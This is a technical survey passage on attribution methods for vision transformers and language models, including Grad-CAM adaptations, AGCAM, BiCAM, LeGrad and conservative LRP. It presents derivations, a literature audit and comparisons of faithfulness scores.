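Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, describes TransMM as one of the strongest attribution methods for ViTs and tries to improve it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features with only a few active at once, scores each patch by its features and their effect on the logit. These scores strengthen or weaken the attention weights in TransMM. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, the change improved three measures of faithfulness by 1.8% to 43.0%. The largest gain was on Faithfulness Correlation, which Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found to be poor at telling attribution methods apart. Their comparison of 13 methods includes rollout and AttnLRP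 but neither of Chefer's methods.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiLRP* that Transformer Attribution has no rules for newer vision transformers that merge patches between stages or restrict attention to shifting windows. They describe it as conserving relevance on ordinary transformers, which is true of its propagation step but not of the map that users see. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learn to Rank* that methods that propagate attention weights or gradients may under-represent the parts of a transformer outside attention. This concern applies to TransMM on any architecture. The table it updates has no entry for the MLPs, so they can affect its map only by changing the attention weights or their gradients.

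## Grad-CAM on vision transformers (2020–2026)

Grad-CAM is simpler than relevance propagation because it needs only the activations of one layer and one backward pass, with no special rules. However, the most direct adaptation to a ViT produces a blank map if the model classifies from its class token. This adaptation replaces the last convolutional layer with the last transformer block, treats the 768 coordinates of each token as channels, and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, the same resolution as the original Grad-CAM maps.

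### Why the last block gives a blank map

Let $z_0$ be the class token's vector after the last block, and $z_1,\dots,z_{196}$ the vectors of the patch tokens. The classifier uses only $z_0$:

$$f=w^\top\mathrm{LN}(z_0)+b$$

No patch token appears in this formula, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}=0\quad(i=1,\dots,196),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{ik}}=0,\qquad L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kz_{ik}\Big)=0$$

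The final LayerNorm, the last MLP and the MLP's LayerNorm never mix tokens, so the gradients at the patch positions stay zero all the way back to the output of the last attention step. Just before that step they are no longer zero, because the class token draws on the patch tokens' keys and values. The zero gradients are correct, since the final patch vectors have no effect on the prediction.

Some ViTs average their patch tokens instead of using a class token, and the simple port of Grad-CAM works on them without adaptation. If $f=w^\top\frac1{196}\sum_iz_i+b$, every patch token has the gradient $w/196$, and the score of patch $i$ before the ReLU is $w^\top z_i/196$. This is class activation mapping, which Grad-CAM generalised.

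Chefer and colleagues pointed out the zero gradients in 2020, when they needed Grad-CAM as a baseline. They used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map, which they described as the best way they had found but did not derive. Grad-CAM's weak scores in their comparison come from this particular version.

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, instead averaged the gradients over all tokens, including the class token. In the last block, this would produce a visible map, but all its channel weights would come from the class token, which the map leaves out. They used features from layer 8 of ViT-B/16, the base model with 16 × 16 patches, because that layer gave the best results in a search over layers.

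### What an adapter has to choose

Wall and colleagues give a taxonomy of the options. The first choice is where in a block to take the feature map from, and they list six places. The last column of the table below follows from the derivation above.

| Source of the features | Shape in ViT-B/16 | Patch-token gradients in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first LayerNorm, before attention | 197 × 768 | Non-zero |
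| Attention weights | 12 × 197 × 197 | Non-zero only in the class token's row |
| Outputs of the heads | 12 × 197 × 64 | Zero |
| Output of the second LayerNorm | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| Output of the whole block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

The popular library pytorch-grad-cam uses the first LayerNorm in a block, which avoids a blank map even in the last block. Wall and colleagues describe the features there as free of influence from other patches. That is strictly true only in the first block, since by the twelfth each token has been through eleven rounds of attention. Attention weights are structured differently from these features, and only their heads resemble channels.

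The next choice is whose gradients should weight the channels. One option is to average over the patches, as Grad-CAM does over positions, and the other is to take the class token's gradient alone:

$$\tilde\alpha_k=\frac1{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial f}{\partial F_{ik}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\hat\alpha_k=\frac{\partial f}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

Here $F$ is the chosen feature map and row 0 belongs to the class token. The class token's gradient is never all zeros, but using it requires assuming that coordinate $k$ means the same thing in a patch token as in the class token. At the output of the last block, if we ignore the final LayerNorm, this amounts to running the classifier on each patch token, although it was trained only on class tokens. Averaging over patches is also questionable, because a token coordinate, unlike a convolutional filter, is not guaranteed to respond to the same pattern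 everywhere. *TextCAM* (2025), which attaches text descriptions to such maps, reports that the channel weights can be less stable in some transformers and attributes this to the mixing of tokens.

For attention weights and head outputs, the scores can also depend on whether the heads are added before or after the ReLU. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 to patch A and another contributes −0.4, while both contribute 0.1 to patch B. Adding the heads before the ReLU gives A a score of 0.1 and B 0.2. Applying the ReLU to each head first gives A 0.5 and B 0.2, which reverses their ranking.

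Finally, the program maps the scores back onto the image. It drops the class token and fills the grid row by row, in the order the model cut out the patches. Some models have other tokens that don't correspond to image patches and must also be dropped, such as registers or the distillation token of DeiT, a ViT that learns partly from another network's predictions. Dropping the wrong token shifts scores to neighbouring patches, though the heatmap may still look reasonable.

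### One image, one map out of more than a hundred

Wall and colleagues illustrate their taxonomy with a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classifies correctly. One complete set of choices for such an image is to use the first LayerNorm of block 12 and average the gradients over the patches.

| Step | Shape |
|---|---|
| Load the image | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Cut it into patches, embed them and add the class token | 197 × 768 |
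| Run eleven blocks and the first LayerNorm of the twelfth; store the result as $F$ | 197 × 768 |
| Finish the forward pass and select the terrier's logit from 1,000 | 1 |
| Backpropagate from that logit to $F$ | 197 × 768 |
| Drop the class token's gradient and average over the patches | 768 |
| Drop the class token from $F$ and take each patch's dot product with the weights | 196 |
| Apply the ReLU and fill the grid | 14 × 14 |
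| Enlarge the map and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 | 224 × 224 |

Only the sixth and seventh steps are Grad-CAM in the original sense. For the same logit of the same model, 12 blocks, 6 sources of features and 2 kinds of gradient give 144 ways to carry out the procedure. A few of these produce blank maps, but there are further variants because ReLU can be applied before or after summing over heads, and because people also present raw attention as Grad-CAM.

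For the terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often produced more plausible maps than the last one. A single image without a faithfulness test cannot show which choice is best, but it does show how much freedom an author has to pick the most convincing map, even unintentionally.

Inverted maps also appear in measurements. Bousselham and colleagues ran their version of Grad-CAM on four sizes of OpenCLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They masked pixels of ImageNet images, using maps for the predicted class, and reported the area under the accuracy curve.

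| Model | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.01 | 36.52 |
| ViT-L/14 | 45.24 | 23.81 |
| ViT-H/14 | 45.26 | 40.98 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 40.06 | 57.53 |

In the largest model, masking the supposedly most relevant pixels did much less damage than masking the least relevant ones, so reversing the map's relevance ranking would have improved it. The smallest model had the same problem to a lesser degree, but explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved its scores to 45.26 and 22.86. Attention rollout was also inverted on the largest model, at 38.44 and 48.72, while gradient-weighted attention (TransMM) was not.

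An unreported choice can undermine a conclusion about the models themselves. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient-weighted rollout on four models that they had trained to classify blood cells:

| Model | Grad-CAM, insertion (higher) | Grad-CAM, deletion (lower) | Rollout, insertion | Rollout, deletion |
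|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| DeiT | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| DINO | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Swin | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM consistently does better and that DINO is the most explainable of the four. The first claim does not fit these figures, in which rollout matches or beats Grad-CAM on ViT and Swin. The second is hard to assess because the paper says only that the gradients come from "a selected transformer layer". DINO may be easier to explain, or the chosen layer may have worked better for DINO than for the other models.

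### The audit of 175 papers

To find out how common such gaps are, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept the roughly 550 available from the open-access site for the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of NeurIPS (a machine learning conference) or the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened these by hand, then read and coded all 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer.

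| What the paper offers as the basis for its method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only work on Grad-CAM for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification of its own, or a transformer adaptation that it says it follows | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer adaptation, without saying that it follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Half of the 26 papers in the second row describe their own method, and the other half follow one of those methods. Eight papers follow the method in ALBEF, a 2021 model for images and text, and three follow the workaround of Chefer and colleagues. Selvaraju, the first author of Grad-CAM, also co-wrote the ALBEF paper. Several of the 13 method descriptions do not specify which activations are used or what happens to the class token.

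In 135 of the 175 papers, Grad-CAM only supplies illustrations. In another 23, it is part of a working system, where it might produce a first guess at an object's outline or determine which patches to mask. In those systems, computing Grad-CAM from a different block or gradient could change the output as well as the figures.

The percentages come from a restricted set of sources that excluded most journals, many conferences and nearly all preprints, and the count for 2026 stops in April. Wall and colleagues also added earlier papers that the surveyed ones relied on for their method, which probably makes documented adaptations look slightly more common than they are. On the other hand, the audit judged only the text, and a paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM may come with code that fully specifies the adaptation. Categorizing papers with vague descriptions required interpretation.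 The audit also did not test whether the maps were faithful, which a fully specified method does not guarantee.

### Maps for single words

Of the audited papers, 54 concern models that combine images and text. Some of these models, including ALBEF and its successor BLIP, use cross-attention from the text to the image. The attention weights form a table with one row per word piece and one column per image patch. This makes it possible to draw a separate map for each word, which Grad-CAM on an image classifier cannot do.

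Let $A^h_{ji}$ be the attention from word $j$ to patch $i$ in head $h$, and $f$ the model's score for how well the text matches the image. With $n$ patches, the map for word $j$ is

$$\alpha_{h,j}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^h_{ji}},\qquad L_{j,i}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\alpha_{h,j}A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Fewer features are suitable for Grad-CAM in a cross-attention step, because the step's output has one vector per text token and can't be arranged in an image grid. Only the attention table and the image tokens that enter the step have one entry per patch.

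Wall and colleagues drew these maps for BLIP with the caption "A dog on a white bed". The maps changed from word to word and from layer to layer, and localisation was clearest in the middle layers. In the last layers the maps faded out, because the matching score depends on the text's class token and the gradients of the other words approach zero. This is the same zero-gradient problem, on the text side. One remedy takes the head weights from the text's class token and applies them to the attention of the word of interest. Every word then gets the same head weights, so the maps for "dog" and "bed" differ only because the two words have different attention.

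ALBEF offers two kinds of map. One uses the class token's self-attention in the last layer of the image encoder, with gradients from the similarity score between the separate image and text vectors. The other uses cross-attention in the third layer of the encoder that combines text and image, with gradients from the matching score, and averages over heads and words. ALBEF reports that the second gives finer localisation. A later system for answering questions about pictures multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its own gradient and sums over words and heads. Its paper also calls this Grad-CAM, but the method does not average gradients over positions and is much closer to TransMM.

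CLIP has no cross-attention. It encodes image and text separately and compares the two vectors. A segmentation method called CLIP-ES therefore applies Grad-CAM to the first LayerNorm of the image encoder's last block. It replaces the logit with a softmax over the scores of several written class names:

$$s_c=\frac{e^{Y_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{Y_{c'}}},\qquad\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F}=s_c\Big(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial F}-\sum_{c'}s_{c'}\frac{\partial Y_{c'}}{\partial F}\Big)$$

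where $Y_c$ is the score of class $c$. A change that raises all the class scores equally now has no gradient, so the channel weights favour what separates the class from its rivals. CLIP-ES's authors also compared two ways of summarising the image. Averaging the patch tokens gave more complete maps, while the class token gave sharper maps that missed parts of the object.

### AGCAM

A few methods drop the channel weights and build a class activation map from attention instead. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, introduced AGCAM, which combines the class token's attention in every head of every block with its gradients:

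$$L=\sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\mathrm{sigmoid}(S^{lh})\circ\mathrm{ReLU}(G^{lh})$$

$S^{lh}$ contains the class token's attention scores with all tokens before the softmax, and $G^{lh}$ contains the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weights after the softmax. This gradient follows only the class token's own path through the residual connections and MLPs, so it omits any effect through attention in later blocks. Apart from this restriction on the gradient and the use of the sigmoid, AGCAM is the same as the class token's row of Grad-SAM.

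The sigmoid is used to suppress the bright spots that attention maps show on empty background. It squeezes each number separately into the range from 0 to 1. Softmax turns matches of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the sigmoid turns them into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The relative differences are smaller with the sigmoid, so the gradients have more influence on the final map.

AGCAM can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function, a side effect of the sigmoid that Leem and Seo do not discuss. Adding the same number to all the matches changes the sigmoid values but leaves the softmax unchanged. If we subtract 3 from each match in the example, the sigmoid values become 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. Adding the same vector to every key causes such a shift without affecting any prediction. Sundararajan and his co-authors had raised the same objection against LRP.

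They also argue that combining sigmoid features with softmax gradients makes little difference, on the assumption that

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}\approx1$$

for an attention weight $p$ and the corresponding sigmoid value $q$. With attention spread evenly over 197 tokens and matches near zero, $p$ is about 0.005 and $q$ about 0.5, which makes the ratio about 0.02. A constant factor would not change a ranking, but this one varies with $p$. The case for AGCAM therefore rests on its test results.

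On ImageNet, Leem and Seo measured the area between two perturbation curves, one from removing the least relevant pixels first and the other from removing the most relevant first. AGCAM scored 0.3691, compared with 0.3404 for Transformer Attribution, 0.2685 for rollout and 0.0693 for plain Grad-CAM. Its lead was larger in locating objects, where its overlap with the annotated boxes was 0.52 and Transformer Attribution's was 0.20. Part of that gap comes from the test, which rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as object, so a map with one bright peak yields a tiny box. Transformer Attribution had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.22, which means that the area it marked was nearly all on the object but covered little of it.

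### BiCAM and negative evidence

AGCAM's ReLU discards evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM's does. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, presented BiCAM, which keeps it. For each of the last eight blocks, BiCAM gives patch $i$ the score

$$m_i=\sum_h a^h_i\,\Big(v^h_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o^h}\Big)$$

and adds up the blocks. Here $v^h_i$ is the patch's value vector in head $h$, $o^h$ is what the class token receives from that head, and $a^h_i$ is the class token's attention to the patch after a softened softmax that first halves all the matches. Since $o^h$ is the sum of all value vectors weighted by attention, the term in brackets is simply the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weight. BiCAM therefore multiplies attention by its gradient, as Grad-SAM, TransMM and AGCAM do, but without removing the negative products.

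In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the scores for the class "tusker" are positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the scores for "zebra" have the opposite signs. A negative score means that slightly strengthening the patch's contribution would lower that class's logit. Su and Luo acknowledge that it does not show what would happen if the zebra were absent.

The faithfulness test blacks out the 196 patches one at a time. The scores are again areas between two curves. The last two columns are for images that contain two classes of object.

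| Method | ImageNet | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AGCAM | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

The first three ImageNet figures match Leem and Seo's to four decimal places, although the two papers describe different ways of removing pixels. The figures appear to be carried over from the earlier paper, so BiCAM's lead of 0.013 may partly reflect a different procedure. On ImageNet, BiCAM was slightly worse than AGCAM when the most important patches were removed first, and better only when the least important were removed first. The larger leads on pictures with two objects are better evidence, and they make sense because negative scores can mark the competing object.

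Su and Luo chose settings that gave up some faithfulness for better-looking maps. On Pascal VOC, using all 12 blocks would have raised faithfulness from 0.4626 to 0.4746, and softening the attention further would have raised it to 0.4900. The chosen settings located objects best, with an overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for these alternatives.

They also used the ratio of positive to negative scores to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The ratio rose under all three attacks they tried, and detection reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they threshold the difference between the altered image's ratio and the clean original's, and a defender would not normally have the original.

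### Gradients alone, and search

LeGrad, the method that Bousselham and colleagues tested against Grad-CAM, avoids the zero gradients by explaining a different score. After every block, it averages all the tokens and applies the classifier to this average. It then takes the gradient of this score with respect to that block's attention weights, removes negative values, and averages over heads and blocks without multiplying by the attention. The score depends on every token because every token is part of the average.

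On OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, LeGrad's overlap with object outlines was 58.7%, compared with 44.5% for Grad-CAM and 47.5% for TransMM. In the perturbation test that removes the most relevant pixels first, LeGrad scored 15.06 and Grad-CAM 36.52 (lower is better), and LeGrad stayed ahead of Grad-CAM on all the larger models. It processes 96 images per second, almost as many as Grad-CAM's 108. However, LeGrad differentiates scores computed from the average token of an intermediate block, which the model never uses to classify. The perturbation results suggest that these scores are close enough to the model's own for ranking patches, but the resulting values are not shares of the real logit.

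Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods that search for the best regions to keep or remove now score highest on insertion and deletion tests, ahead of gradient methods such as Grad-CAM. This is partly because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. A greedy search that ranks 64 regions needs about 2,000 runs of the model, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

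## Restoring conservation by freezing attention and normalisation (2022)

Grad-CAM, TransMM and most related methods depend on gradients, and their designers evaluated them mainly with perturbation tests and visual inspection. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) gave the first analysis of where gradient-based attribution fails inside a transformer. They found that attention heads and LayerNorm break conservation, and they restored it in both by changing a few lines of code. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. The team included Wolf, who had co-written Transformer Attribution and TransMM, and Montavon and Müller, who had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced LRP.

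### Gradient × input as a relevance rule

Gradient × input usually scores only the input, but the same formula works at any layer. For a component that turns activations $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$, let

$$R(x_i)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},\qquad R(y_j)=y_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The chain rule connects the two gradients, and substituting one definition into the other gives

$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

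This is an LRP-style propagation rule, and Chefer and colleagues had used the same formula as their general rule. We can use it to check conservation one component at a time by comparing the total relevance on each side of the component.

The totals match if $\sum_i x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i=y_j$ for every output, which holds for any function whose output grows in proportion to its input. Linear layers without a bias, ReLU and residual connections meet this condition. A product of two activations does not, because it quadruples when both double, which is why Chefer and colleagues had found that relevance doubles at a matrix multiplication. LayerNorm loses relevance instead, since doubling its input leaves its output unchanged.

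### What an attention head adds

Ali and colleagues write each output of an attention head as an average of token vectors, $y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}x_i$, and treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer. The attention weights $p_{ij}$ come from matching scores $q_{ij}$, which compare token $x_i$ with the token $x'_j$ that supplies the query. Their first proposition states that

$$\sum_iR(x_i)+\sum_jR(x'_j)=\sum_jR(y_j)+2\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

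$\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between matching scores and token contents, computed with the attention weights of position $j$ as probabilities. Conservation fails whenever the last term is not zero. A token affects the output through its content and the attention weight it receives, and gradient × input counts both effects. The head receives too much relevance if the tokens with high matching scores push the logit up, and too little if they push it down.

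The proposition assumes that scores and contents both average zero. This assumption is unnecessary, because the two extra terms in the paper's general equation each equal the covariance even without it.

For a small example, take two tokens with one coordinate each, 2 and 1, and a query of 1. Let the matching score be 1.1 × token × query. The scores are 2.2 and 1.1, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.75. If that output is the logit, the relevances are:

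| | Gradient × input | With the attention weights held constant |
|---|---|---|
| First token (2) | 1.91 | 1.50 |
| Second token (1) | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Query | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.16 | 1.75 |

Gradient × input assigns 0.41 too much relevance in total, but almost none to the second token. Increasing that token would raise the output directly but also lower it by drawing attention away from the larger first token, and these two effects nearly cancel.

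### What LayerNorm removes

The second proposition covers LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift:

$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_iR(y_i)$$

The bracket equals $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon=0.00001$ and a variance of 1, about one hundred-thousandth of the total relevance remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

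The example input $x=(3,1,2)$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. The score to explain is the first normalised output, 1/0.82, or about 1.22. The last column shows how much the score falls when we set one input to zero and recompute everything.

| Input | Gradient × input | With the scale held constant | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.16 |
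| 2 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.11 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 0 | 1.22 | 2.49 |

Holding the scale constant restores the total and credits the first input with its full effect, but it gives the second input the wrong sign. The second input raises the mean, which lowers the score, and it also changes the spread, which the frozen version ignores. Conservation therefore makes the scores add up but doesn't guarantee that each one matches its input's real effect.

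In a transformer, LayerNorm works on each token separately, so the cancellation happens within each token. Just before the LayerNorm that precedes BERT's first block, gradient × input with the position vector included is close to zero for every token, however much the token affects the model's output. This may partly explain why the dot product did so badly on BERT in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues.

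The problem is easy to miss. For *HiLRP* (2026), Nishankar and colleagues applied existing transformer rules to five vision models whose other layers had no rules yet. In four of them, the relevance at the input added up to 0.00 of the logit. The maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.93 in the pointing game, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. One cause of the lost relevance is that a popular library of image models defines its own versions of LayerNorm, which can bypass a programmer's modification without an error message. *HiLRP* therefore stops the program if a normalisation layer runs unmodified.

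### Freezing the weights and the scale

Ali and colleagues repair the attention head by treating its attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and LRP's basic proportional rule applies:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

For LayerNorm they hold only the division by the standard deviation constant. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so it stays in the calculation:

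$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij}-\frac1N)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j}-\frac1N)}\,R(y_j)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and the constant scale has cancelled. The paper describes $N$ as the number of tokens, although LayerNorm in a standard transformer averages over the coordinates of one token. The algebra is the same for any list of $N$ numbers.

Nobody has to program these fractions. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a function called `detach` that keeps a number's value but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The whole method consists of two changes to the forward pass,

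$$y_j=\sum_ix_i\,[p_{ij}]_{\text{detach}},\qquad y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathbb E[x]}{\big[\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\big]_{\text{detach}}}$$

followed by ordinary gradient × input. The model's predictions stay the same. The backward pass has less to compute, and on SST-2 the average explanation took 12 milliseconds instead of 17.

This shortcut works because LRP's denominators cancel from layer to layer in a piecewise linear network, as Shrikumar and colleagues explained in 2016. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) later gave proofs for each type of layer in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They also point out that the shortcut doesn't need the epsilon rule, because it has no denominator to stabilise.

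Freezing LayerNorm's scale makes it behave in the backward pass much like batch normalisation in convolutional networks, which is already a linear layer at test time.

Arras and colleagues report that the 2022 code had no rule for the activation function in the MLP, and they credit the first complete implementation to a 2023 paper. GELU's output is not proportional to its input, so gradient × input does not conserve relevance across it. At an input of 1, GELU returns 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so gradient × input turns a relevance of 0.84 into 1.08. At −1, it turns −0.16 into +0.08. The later code multiplies the input by a frozen ratio of output to input, so relevance passes through GELU unchanged.

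Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, say that LRP for transformers has ignored residual connections. This seems wrong for the detached version, because backpropagation follows both branches of the addition and gives each one relevance in proportion to its value, which conserves the total. Otsuki and colleagues split relevance by absolute size instead. If a residual connection adds 6 and −1 and the sum has a relevance of 5, their branches get 4.29 and 0.71, whereas a proportional split would give 6 and −1. Their method avoids large opposing scores but hides that the second branch lowered the sum. They tested it on a convolutional network with residual connections, not on a transformer.

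### The precedent in recurrent networks

Holding attention weights constant was not a new idea. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal, and LRP needed a rule for that product too. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four:

| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal |
|---|---|---|
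| Signal-take-all | None | All |
| Proportional | In proportion to its value | In proportion to its value |
| Absolute | In proportion to its absolute value | In proportion to its absolute value |
| Half | Half | Half |

Some of the same researchers had proposed signal-take-all in 2017, arguing that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. The 2019 chapter added a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules by expanding a layer's relevance around a nearby point where it is zero. For the gated product, they model the relevance as

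$$\hat R(z_g,z_s)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the inputs of the gate and the signal, and $c$ is a constant. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the product can vanish only if $z_s=0$. The nearest such point leaves the gate where it was and moves only the signal. In an expansion around that point the gate's term is zero, and the signal receives everything. With tanh this is approximate, because tanh flattens out for large inputs. If the signal is linear, it is exact.

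The argument fits attention even better, because softmax weights are also never exactly zero and the value vectors they multiply are linear in the tokens. Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM work as both theoretical justification and evidence that the strategy works.

That evidence was strong for LSTMs. Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, in order of relevance. Signal-take-all did about as well as leave-one-out at finding the words that supported a correct prediction, and better than gradient × input. The other three rules were almost no better than random. In a second test, they trained 50 small LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, where the correct relevance of each number is proportional to its value. Signal-take-all and gradient × input both reproduced this proportionality almost perfectly.

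These results also cast doubt on earlier work on transformers. The 2019 study of attention heads in translation models by Voita, Talbot and colleagues used the proportional rule for products, and the normalisation in Transformer Attribution gives each factor half the relevance. Both rules had failed on LSTMs, though nobody had shown that they fail in the same way on attention.

Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, had described LSTM gates as weights that change at each time step, which is almost exactly how the 2022 paper describes attention. So the attention rule was adapted from an existing rule that already had a theory behind it, and the code was ordinary gradient × input. The two propositions and the LayerNorm rule were new. The paper's short mathematical analysis identified a specific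 fault, whereas earlier papers had only compared scores.

### Tests on text, digits and molecules

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by plotting the sum of the scores against the model's output. On SST-2 and on handwritten digits, the sums from their method nearly equalled the output. Those from Gradient × input did not, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it. Ali and colleagues attributed their method's small deviations to biases in linear layers, though the lack of a rule for activation functions could also have contributed.

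The main experiments used seven text classification tasks, one data set of digit images and one of molecules. The text models took their word embeddings from BERT. The researchers divided each digit image into irregular patches and gave them as a graph to Graphormer, a transformer for graphs. Graphormer also classified 1,522 molecules by whether they inhibit the enzyme BACE-1. The researchers did not test a ViT.

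In the activation test, the researchers start with an empty input (for text, a row of "unknown" tokens) and add the original parts back, most relevant first. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. Five of the nine data sets are shown here.

| Method | IMDb | SST-2 | Hateful tweets | Digits | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.324 | 0.624 |
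| Attention, last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.862 | 0.620 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.358 | 0.653 |
| TransMM | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.426 | 0.675 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.942 | 0.646 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.942 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.947 | 0.702 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.707 |

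Using both rules together scored highest on all nine data sets, but most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule. Averaged over the nine, the LayerNorm rule alone added 0.049 to the score of gradient × input, the attention rule alone added 0.009, and both together added 0.055. The attention rule alone made the results slightly worse on IMDb and on the molecules. This matches the propositions, since LayerNorm removes almost all relevance, while the covariance term for attention may be large or small.

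The test also favours methods with signed scores, since rollout and TransMM cannot leave the words that oppose the class until last. This doesn't affect the comparison between gradient × input and its repaired versions.

In the pruning test, the researchers removed the parts with the smallest absolute relevance first and measured the squared change in the logits, where lower is better. On SST-2, the error was 2.10 for gradient × input, 2.02 with the attention rule, 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both. On the molecules, gradient × input scored 2.06, worse than random removal at 1.95, and using both rules reduced the error to 1.61.

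A later test on larger language models gives clearer evidence of the difference. Arras and colleagues used about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, but a noun of the opposite number stands between them. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and counted how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

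| Scores | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |

On GPT-2, gradient × input did no better than chance. The CP-LRP code in this test included the rule for activation functions, so the gain does not come from attention and LayerNorm alone. The annotations mark the word that should determine the verb, but a model can reach the right form without relying on that word.

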